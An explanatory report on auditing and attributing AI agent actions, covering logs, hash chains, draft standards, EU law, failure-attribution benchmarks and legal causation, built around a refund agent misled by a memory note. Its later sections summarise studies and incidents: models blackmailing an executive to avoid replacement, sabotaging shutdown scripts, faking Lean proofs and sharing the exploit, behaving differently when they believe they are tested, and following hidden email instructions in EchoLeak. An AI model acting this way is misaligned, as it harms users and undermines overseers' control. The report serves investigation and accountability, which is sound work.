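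The refund crossed similar boundaries, because the delay came from the carrier, the model from a vendor and everything else from the shop. Even a coarse record of such a chain can narrow an investigation by showing whom to ask next. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) gives the example of a record showing only that one organisation used another's AI service and passed the result to a third.

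Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture such records. Developers can write code that logs chosen events, or the platform can log all the data that passes through it. Logs of chosen events are easier to store and read, but a developer who never thought about memory would not log the note. Logging everything would capture the note, along with a lot of irrelevant material. An agent's harness is a convenient place to log everything, because it assembles each context before the model receives it.

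A harder problem is that the organisations keeping the records may be the ones a full record would show to be at fault. But they also have some reason to keep good records, since good records can clear them. The carrier, for example, could show that it had correctly reported a 9-day delay.

### From data flows to agents and approvals

Nian and colleagues adapt the argument to agents. They set out five conditions for an audit that can reach a defensible verdict:

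| Condition | Auditor's question | What the shop would need to have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The refund call, with its amount, order number and stated reason |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The delay, and the policy in force that day |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the customer's request to the refund tool |
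| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Logs often lack the context needed to judge an action. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a reworded version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

Recording all this need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a tool that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Aegis records which agent made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. The researchers evaluated their own tools and have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

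Ojewale and colleagues focus more on the people around the model. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, how staff had configured it and who had approved that. This information is often spread across emails, configuration files and several software tools.

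Their audit trail therefore records human decisions alongside technical events. These include approvals, which authorise something such as a launch, waivers, which permit an exception to a normal control, and attestations, which are formal statements, for example that the company has a licence for its data. Each entry names the person who made the decision and gives their reasons and any conditions. In the refund case, an entry might show that a manager turned on automatic memory under a waiver, without any test of how it would affect refunds. This may be more useful for accountability than an exact influence score for the memory note, because it identifies someone who can answer questions.

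The two proposals complement each other. Nian and colleagues point out that Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail follows a model through training, deployment and monitoring, but doesn't cover the individual tool calls and retries of an agent run. Neither proposal records which inputs influenced an action. Ojewale and colleagues say their trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation", and Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

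### A usable record of the refund

Putting these proposals together with what a rerun requires, the shop would need something like this:

| Part of the record | In the refund case | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact release, sampling settings and tool descriptions | Run the same agent again |
| Full context | The exact wording and order of all four inputs | Check the rules, and test inputs by removing them |
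| Source and time of each input | When the carrier replied, and which session saved the note | Trace an error to its origin |
| Tool calls | The tracking lookup and the refund call, with their results | Establish what happened |
| Permissions | The agent's refund limit and who set it | Decide whether the agent had authority |
| Approvals | Who approved the launch and the use of memory | Find the people who can explain those choices |

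The table has no row for influence because nobody has measured it when the agent acts. If the shop later reruns the case and finds that the refund depended on the note, it should add the finding as a separate entry, with the date, the method and the number of reruns. Otherwise a reader might mistake this inference for something the harness logged when the agent acted.

### What a hash chain proves

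A log is weak evidence if the shop can secretly edit it. Hash chaining is the standard way to make edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character code, and changing a single letter of the text produces a very different one.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents that uses this rule:

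**previous hash in record N = SHA-256(record N − 1 in standard form)**

The standard form fixes details such as the order of the fields, so that the same content always gives the same hash. A short log of the refund would look like this:

| Record | Content | Previous hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts | None |
| 2 | The tracking lookup returns "9 days late" | Hash of record 1 |
| 3 | The agent calls the refund tool | Hash of record 2 |
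| 4 | The run ends | Hash of record 3 |

Suppose an employee later changes "9" to "16" in record 2 to make the refund look justified. An auditor who recalculates the hash of record 2 will find that it no longer matches the one stored in record 3. The employee could update the stored hash, but that would change record 3's own hash, so record 4 would need updating too.

Someone who controls the whole file can change entries and recompute the hashes, producing a false log whose hashes all match. Detecting this requires a record outside the shop's control. Sharif recommends storing a hash of the whole session in a separate system that only accepts additions. Digital signatures also help if the person editing the log can't use the signing key.

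With a good anchor, the chain shows that nobody has altered the records since the shop anchored them. It doesn't show that the records are complete or true. If the harness never logged the memory note, every hash will match, but the cause of the refund will still be missing. The chain also protects a faulty scanner's reading just as well as a correct one.

Independent records offer some protection against both problems. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and outside services each record their own side of an interaction. The payment company, for instance, would log the refund request it received, and an auditor could compare this with the shop's record. The paper acknowledges that the design can't help if a service refuses to keep records or all the parties collude.

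### Draft standards

Logs from different companies are easier to compare if they share a format, but agent logs don't have an agreed one yet. Several proposals have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless someone updates it.

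In May 2026, Kühlewind asked for a session at an IETF meeting as a step towards a working group on the subject. In the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), he or she argued that existing logs don't connect what a user wanted with the permissions and actions that followed. The IETF declined the request in July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft in September, which is valid until March 2027. Sharif's draft expired in September 2026. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), another draft from that month, puts a hash-chained log, a signature and a program for checking them into a single file.

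These drafts standardise how to record events. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft has four types of record, for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Sharif's records include tool calls, decisions and escalations to a person. Neither draft has a field for the result of an influence test.

Both drafts have fields that a reader could mistake for a record of what influenced the action. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example of an action record, a field called "parent_id" identifies the interaction that "motivated the action". For the refund, this would presumably be the customer's message, which asked only where the parcel was. Sharif's decision records can name the policy that governed a decision. The shop's agent might enter the 14-day policy there, although it issued the refund despite that policy. Neither draft requires anyone to test such an entry, so an auditor should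 treat it as a claim about influence.

### Seeing is not the same as holding to account

Even a complete and truthful record may change nothing. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that people can see inside a system without being able to hold anyone to account for it. They may have no power to act on a problem they see. An organisation can also disclose so much that the important facts are hard to find, and people may not understand what they see. A customer who received the agent's full trajectory would have trouble both finding the important facts and understanding them.

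Norval and colleagues accept that transparency isn't enough by itself. They call for "reviewability", which means designing records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The customer might get two sentences about the delay and the 14-day rule, while the accountant gets the approvals and an engineer gets the full context.

This deals with excessive and confusing disclosure, but not with the lack of power. A customer with a perfect explanation still needs a manager, regulator or court that can make the shop act. The organisation that keeps the logs usually also controls who can read them. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails may shift the work of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies.

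The original argument is only that accountability requires records, so the objection does not refute it. The objection does count against the further hope that organisations with better records will behave better. Ojewale and colleagues list whether they do among the questions that field experiments still need to test.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives regulators and members of the public some of this power. Its main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or filter job applications. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the system used by the lender with the loan query could if it assessed applicants.

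- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- **Retention (Articles 19 and 26).** The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.
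- **Explanation (Article 86).** When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

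None of these articles explicitly requires a record of influence. Article 12, which covers the logging of events, comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, because their logs must include the input data that led to a match. Article 86 could require more, because the "main elements" of a decision might mean the factors that made a difference. But it doesn't require anyone to measure these factors or record them in advance. A lender could try to comply by listing the income and debts it considered, and courts would have to decide whether that was enough.

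The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already goes further in some cases. Singh and colleagues noted in 2018 that scholars disagreed about how much explanation the law required for automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask for an explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach a result. The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by explaining how much the result would have changed with different data.

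This is a statement about counterfactual dependence, and a company that uses a neural network would normally have to test the network to make that statement honestly. However, the company only has to explain a decision when someone asks, so it could keep the inputs and the model and run the test then, without attaching influence scores to every decision.

### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is the smallest of the burdens. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 log records a day would need about 4–7 GB a year. Those records contain hashes in place of the inputs, so full contexts would take more space. If a run makes 50 model calls and its context grows steadily to 400 KB of text, saving the whole context at every call would take about 10 MB. The harness mostly adds to the end of the context, so the shop could save each new piece of text once and need only about 400 KB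 per run. At 1,000 runs a day, that would come to about 146 GB a year, which is cheap to store.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because the full context contains whatever customers write. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and allows only their hashes. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a saved text is genuine, but can't recover the text from it. If the shop keeps no other copy, nobody can check the delay against the 14-day rule or rerun the agent without the memory note. The draft therefore lets organisations keep the raw data in a separate system with stricter access controls.

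Hashes also protect less than they seem to, because someone can find the order number behind a hash by hashing each possible order number until one matches. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that even registering a hash with an outside service reveals that an interaction took place at a particular time.

Customers may also ask the shop to delete their data. Under Sharif's draft, the shop would replace the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, so the next record in the chain still has a hash to match. An auditor could see that the shop had deleted a record and read the stated reason, but could no longer read the record's contents.

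A sensible compromise is to keep full contexts for a limited period, long enough for problems to emerge, and to keep approvals and hashes for longer. In Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage scenario, the complaint arrives months after the chatbot's launch. A company that deleted its contexts after a few weeks might know who approved the system but be unable to test what influenced the advice. The shop could keep the context of any disputed action until the dispute ends, since the GDPR allows organisations to retain data they need for legal claims.

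Trade secrecy is hardest to deal with when the missing information belongs to another company. The model's vendor may not want to reveal its standing instructions or the model's full reasoning. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the vendor publish a signed pointer, which identifies a record and gives its hash without disclosing the contents. If the vendor later has to produce the record, a court or regulator can check that it is the original. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice similarly ruled that a company must give disputed secrets to the court or regulator, which decides how much the other side may see. Until then, the shop can prove that the vendor's instructions were part of the context, but it can't explain what they contributed to the refund.

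## Finding the source of misaligned behaviour

The shop's developers want to prevent refunds like this one, but the log gives them no obvious place to start. Every tool call worked, the customer was pleased and nothing raised an error. Most research on debugging agents is about finding the step that went wrong in a run that visibly failed. This run looked successful, and the developers need to find which input led the agent to issue the unwanted refund.

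### Which step went wrong

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a failed run in which several agents tried to work out which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Finding the mistake required comparing what each agent received with what it then did.

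Researchers call this task "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first standard benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adapt. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of them.

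Scores have risen a great deal since then:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Best score for the agent | Best score for the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, a sample of text runs | 300 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 54.2% | 23.6% |

The second and third rows come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method builds a graph of how steps use each other's output, then traces each suspected error back to its source and forward to its effects. The LongRCA scores come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which reran older methods on current models alongside its own method. LongRCA's runs average 156 steps, and the best method came within five steps of the labelled error only 36% of the time.

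The high scores on Who&When Pro may partly reflect how the benchmark was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. This makes the labels much more reliable, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs of one agent system, Magentic-One, the inserted error was given away by being the only entry that didn't match the system's own list of instructions.

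They deleted that list before testing, and BLADE still found the exact step in 80.9% of those runs. On natural failures of the same system, it found the step in 31.0%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports a similar gap on another benchmark, where a simple classifier that read one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. Results on natural failures are a better guide to what a developer should expect.

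Labels on natural failures also have a problem, which is that some can be guessed from their position in the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that could fail without any error message. They replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66. In the others, the agent had stopped while the task was still possible, so the label went at the point where it stopped. On several sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time without reading the run. On Who&When, by contrast, always naming the first, middle or last step is right in at most about 16% of runs.

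### Checking a diagnosis by repairing the run

A developer can test a suspected step without relying on labels by correcting it and letting the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scored 13 models this way on 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online retailer. Each model read a whole failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the state before that step, made the replacement and had the original agent continue five times. The score was the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate when they repeated the agent's original action at the same step.

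That subtraction matters because agents often do better on a second attempt. When the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. After the subtraction, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

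In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Replacing the email worked in five out of five reruns for most of the models that tried it. Making the agent look up a particular order nine steps before the email worked in three out of five. Since either change could help, a successful repair shows where developers could intervene, but not necessarily where the problem began.

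Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should rerun the agent from a saved state with only that thing changed, or use a method that has been checked against such reruns. They also warn that a saved state can be incomplete. In one test of 24 states, restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 20 cases because the snapshot had omitted the position of the random-number generator. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because they always agreed.

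Reruns take a lot of resources, so a good reading of the log still helps to choose what to test. Changing the log's layout can make that reading much more accurate. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing their content. On the automatically generated part of Who&When, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's score for identifying the exact step responsible for a failure from 20.6% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 5 improved much less, from 46.4% to 48.8%, perhaps because a stronger model can work out the structure without the grouping.

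Lineage records are of limited help on their own. When Guo and colleagues gave a model a map of which steps drew on which others, its accuracy rose on three sets of runs and fell slightly on a fourth. When they also had the model judge whether each step had used its source correctly, accuracy rose by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four. In the birthplace example, the map would show that the second agent read the program's output, but the developer also needs to know that the agent misread it.

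### What drove an action that looked successful

Failure attribution has nothing to work on when no step failed. Qian and colleagues therefore look for what drove an action, whether or not the outcome was good. Their method shows the model its history one piece at a time and measures how much each new piece raises the probability of the action it eventually took. They call this the temporal gain:

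**gain of piece i = log P(action | pieces 1 to i) − log P(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)**

The gains in the refund case might look like this, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms. The policy comes first in both orders and leaves the chance of a refund at 0.1%.

| Piece | Chance if the note comes first | Gain | Chance if the message comes first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note | 0.2% | 0.69 | 60% | 2.01 |
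| Customer's message | 60% | 5.70 | 8% | 4.38 |
| Tracking result | 80% | 0.29 | 80% | 0.29 |

The message has the largest gain in both orders, because the agent has nobody to refund until a customer writes. The note's gain depends heavily on when the agent reads it. If the harness loads the note at the start of the session, it has little effect until the message arrives, and the message then gets most of the credit for their joint effect. A developer who looked only for the largest gain would miss the note, so the method is safer for making a shortlist of inputs.

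Qian and colleagues then score the sentences within each high-scoring piece, using two measures:

**drop = log P(action | text so far) − log P(action | text so far without the sentence)**

**hold = log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | text so far)**

The drop is a leave-one-out score. The hold is usually negative, and it gets closer to zero as the sentence comes closer to producing the action by itself. Adding the two cancels the terms for the full text, so the final score compares the sentence alone with the rest of the text.

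The hold helps with duplicates. Repeated and irrelevant sentences both have a drop of zero, but a repeated sentence's hold may be close to zero, while an irrelevant sentence's hold will be very low. The hold is less useful for inputs that matter only together. For example, a sentence about ratings won't lead to a refund if the input includes no customer, order or refund tool.

Qian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a refund driven by memory, which isn't among the eight cases they tested. In one of those cases, a financial adviser is instructed to be extremely frugal. A user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop and later reports that the laptop helped to earn $800. When the user then asks about a $1,000 chair, the adviser recommends it. The user's report about the laptop had the highest gain of any piece, and the sentence about the $800 scored highest within it.

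In a case with almost the same structure, an AI fitness coach instructed to favour heavy lifting recommended gentle exercises because it remembered that the user had injured a knee doing squats. In both cases, something the user reported earlier outweighed the agent's original instructions. The scores show this pattern, but they can't show that the coach was right and the adviser was probably wrong.

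The evidence for the method is thin. Qian and colleagues constructed seven of the eight cases, and one model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced all the runs and scores. To check the sentence scores, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the agent's action, and the researchers kept those that all five chose. The method's top-scoring sentence was among them 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. As with A3Bench, these answers show what people find plausible when they read the run, so they can't confirm what influenced the model.

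### Changing the inputs to find the cause

Some of the clearest evidence about misaligned actions comes from experiments that build a scenario and change one part of it at a time. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. The replacement would pursue different goals from those in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

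The researchers then removed the threat of replacement, the conflict of goals or both. When both were removed, no model resorted to blackmail. Either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. Testing the two suspected causes separately and together shows more than deleting one input from one run would.

It also exposed a weakness of constructed scenarios. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Still, an edit could lower the rate of bad behaviour just by making the scenario look artificial.

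A second experiment changed the instructions. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, had found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a series of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions, since they had been asked both to finish a task and to allow shutdown (*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, 2025). When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, it stopped resisting.

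That explanation doesn't cover every model. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sabotaged the shutdown script even when explicitly told not to interfere, in some cases up to 97% of the time. The wording and position of the instructions had a large effect, so ambiguity probably explains some of the resistance. A developer would still have to test each model separately.

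*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) traced this kind of sensitivity to training. It studied agents that can see a measure of their own success, such as a balance or a performance dashboard. Reinforcement learning made a model pursue the displayed payoff to the detriment of its real task, and the model then did the same in subject areas not included in its training. A memory note that refunds earn top ratings is a similar input.

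### When the cause is another agent

An agent's log may show the input that led to a bad action without showing where that input came from. The input may have come from another agent, even if the two never exchanged messages. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove theorems in Lean. One of them, prover-theta, found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. It saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

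If an agent copied the trick, its log would show only that it had read an accepted proof from the library. To find where the trick came from, an investigator would need a record of which agent added each proof, and then prover-theta's log. Deleting the proof from one agent's context and rerunning that agent could show that it depended on the proof, but the proof would remain in the library, where other agents could still read it.

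Finding where a cheat came from doesn't show how much it influenced the agents that saw it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits through a message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The posts may have encouraged them further, but comparing readers with non-readers would overstate the board's influence. To measure its effect, an investigator would have to rerun the same agents from just before they read the board, with and without the posts.

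### From the trigger to an explanation

Suppose the shop has shown by rerunning the agent that the memory note triggered the refund. Reporting that the note explains the behaviour, deleting the note and closing the case could still be a mistake in two ways.

The agent may have a general tendency to pursue ratings. If so, the note is only the triggering cause of the refunds, and the agent's training is a structuring cause. Deleting the note would stop these refunds, but the agent might still promise free delivery when it saw a customer-satisfaction score.

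Or the agent may have no such tendency, and have mistaken the note for an instruction from the shop. A developer who read "refunds earn top ratings" in the log and then saw the refund might conclude that the agent was chasing ratings, when it was trying to do what it thought the shop wanted. Retraining it to care less about ratings would not stop it from mistaking such notes for instructions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to alter an agent's history that would help here. A developer can repair an error in it, attribute the same text to a different source, replace part of it with harmless text of the same length, or insert something new. The shop could use them to design tests on which the two explanations disagree:

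| Change | If the agent pursues ratings | If it mistook the note for an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Label the note as the agent's own observation, with no authority | Refunds continue | Refunds stop |
| Rewrite the note as "the shop refunds late parcels", without mentioning ratings | Refunds become rarer | Refunds continue |
| Remove the note and show a satisfaction score during an unrelated task | The agent bends other rules to raise the score | The agent follows the rules |
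| State that the policy overrides all notes | Refunds may continue | Refunds stop |

The shop should also try a harmless note of the same length, such as one about how long refunds take to arrive. If the refunds continue, mentioning refunds may be enough to prompt them, and neither explanation is right.

There is evidence that the source label alone affects how a model treats a claim. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented a model's own wrong claims, with the wording unchanged, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when they appeared as its own. An agent may therefore be less critical of a note when it treats the note as its own thinking.

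The last test in the table is informative mainly when the refunds continue, since the agent is then very unlikely to have misunderstood. If they stop, the agent may previously have misread the note, or it may still favour high ratings but obey a clear order. The shutdown experiment has a similar limitation. Gemini's compliance shows that it would not have resisted in that setting without the ambiguity, but it doesn't show how the model would behave when nobody had written a clear instruction.

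Several of these tests would also have to begin before the refund. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that an error may have changed the outside world as well as the agent's history. If the developers delete the refund from the history but leave the payment in the shop's database, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen, so they can learn little about the original decision from its response.

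Before the results are in, the shop could set the refund tool to reject refund requests for parcels no more than 14 days late. That would stop these refunds whatever the agent's reason for requesting them. The tests would still be worth running, because an agent that pursues ratings might offer customers vouchers instead.

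## Attributing harm: from influence to responsibility

If the shop proves that the memory note triggered the refunds, it will know what to fix but not who should pay. Suppose it bought the agent's automatic memory from a software vendor and the model from a developer, and nobody noticed the note for months. In that time, 1,000 customers asked about parcels that were less than 14 days late. The agent refunded 800 of them €50 each, and the shop wants its €40,000 back.

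### Four steps to responsibility

To hold someone responsible, the shop would have to establish that:

1. the agent's action caused the harm;
2. an input influenced the action;
3. a person or organisation supplied that input, chose it or failed to check it;
4. that person or organisation had a duty to act differently.

The evidence for the first step is in the shop's accounts and delivery records. If 200 of the 800 parcels later passed the 14-day limit, the shop would have owed those customers a refund anyway, so its loss would be only the €30,000 for the other 600.

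Influence tests help with the second step. If removing the note lowers the refund rate from 0.80 to 0.10, about 525 of those 600 refunds depended on it. The loss due to the note is then about €26,250.

Records of origin help with part of the third step. They can show that the vendor's software saved the note, and an approval log can show which manager turned memory on. Someone can find a missed check only by comparing the log with a list of required checks.

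Neither kind of record establishes the fourth step. Duties come from contracts, statutes and what courts expect of a careful business.

| Party | Its part in the refunds | What records and reruns could show | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory vendor | Its software saved the note and loaded it into later sessions | When it saved the note, and how many refunds depended on it | Whether it should have stopped notes from overriding a customer's policies |
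| Shop, as deployer | It turned memory on and gave the agent a refund tool with no limit | Who approved this, and what tests they ran first | Whether a careful shop would have set a limit |
| Model developer | It trained a model that responds to such notes | Whether other models respond in the same way | Whether it should have trained the model differently or warned its customers |

If the vendor had told customers in its manual to limit refunds before turning memory on, and the shop had ignored this, much of the blame would probably shift from the vendor to the shop, even though the influence scores would stay the same.

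### Legal tests of causation

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a doctor wrongly sent away a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The hospital was not liable for his death, because he would have died even with proper treatment.

This test concerns counterfactual dependence, so reruns are relevant evidence. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that dependence is more likely than not. Of every 100 runs, 80 end in a refund with the note and about 10 would without it. At least 70 of the 80 refunds therefore depended on the note, so the chance that any one of them did is at least 87.5%. For the tracking result, which raised the rate from 0.60 to 0.80, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 25%.

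An input passes this threshold if it more than doubles the chance of the action, which corresponds to a leave-one-out score above log 2, or about 0.69. Courts have sometimes used a similar doubling test with medical statistics, though judges disagree about when it is appropriate. Using the threshold here also requires assuming that the reruns reproduce the original conditions.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two vendors supplied the same false record, each could truthfully argue that the refund would have happened without its copy. In such cases, both count as causes under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, and under Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation.

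Some courts also accept a material contribution to the harm. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker became ill after breathing dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. He won because the dust from that source had contributed materially to his illness. The shop's total loss similarly built up one refund at a time, so a court could treat the note as contributing to it. But a single refund either happened or didn't, so an input that slightly raised its chance contributed to a risk. English courts accept that as enough only in a narrow group of cases, such as some asbestos claims.

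A company proven to have caused harm may still not be liable if the harm was unforeseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil from a ship caught fire in Sydney Harbour and damaged a wharf. The company operating the ship was not liable for the fire because it could not reasonably have foreseen that oil on water would burn. To show that the memory vendor should have foreseen the refunds, the shop would need evidence from outside the run, such as earlier complaints or the vendor's own tests. Published research could also help, since *MemEvoBench* already includes an agent whose memories of past refunds lead it to give unjustified ones.

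A high attribution score therefore doesn't establish fault. No refund would have happened without the customers' messages, but the customers only asked where their parcels were. Fault doesn't require a high score either. The missing refund limit may be the shop's most serious mistake, but it has no score because it was never an input. A warning that the agent read and ignored would score close to zero, but it could prove that somebody knew about the danger.

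### What incident investigators ask for

Investigators who want to prevent a repeat need to look beyond the inputs too. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to individual errors. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** include training data, standing instructions and the harness.
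- **Contextual factors** include the task, the tools and the information the agent received.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did, such as overlooking an input or misunderstanding it. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The refunds could involve all three: a model that responds to ratings, a misleading note combined with an unlimited refund tool, and an agent that treated the note as an instruction.

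To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. The logs should cover the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, along with the reasoning text. System documentation should include the exact model version, its settings and a log of recent changes. Tool information should cover what each tool let the agent do, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. In the refund case, investigators would find the missing limit in the tool information. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues also recommend secure access to the model itself.

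The list contains most of what an investigator would need to rerun the agent and measure influence, though it includes no influence score. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for this information with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. They could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They would look for the answer partly in the model's reasoning text, despite its limits as evidence.

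Records may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. The shop's agent would qualify for longer storage, which would matter because its problem took months to emerge.

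*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found little agreement on how incident reports should describe causes. Under the European Commission's template, reporters first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the root cause to a final report. Under the OECD's framework, they state from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The Commission's approach fits better with influence testing, because the AI Act's deadlines for first reports range from 2 to 15 days, which may be too short for careful reruns. Sidhu and colleagues also propose that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The shop could then report the note's presence as known and its effect as estimated.

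Signs of an incident are often split between companies. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered "downstream attribution". NVIDIA's version relies on watermarks in its models' output, which identify the model but not its inputs.

The same study leaves open how to keep detailed logs while protecting customers' privacy, and notes that people can sometimes re-identify customers even from anonymised records.

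### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, changes how courts deal with missing evidence. It counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Products released before then stay under the previous directive.

The shop couldn't use it to recover the refunds. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. The shop would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

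Suppose instead that a customer buys a home-assistant agent, and it deletes their family photos after reading a memory note that users like a tidy disk. The customer could claim against the company that sold the agent under its own name. The memory vendor or the model developer could also be liable if its component was defective and made the agent defective.

The customer has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The question at the fourth step is therefore whether the product provided the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, how the ability to keep learning after sale affects a product, and that ability could include an agent's automatic memory.

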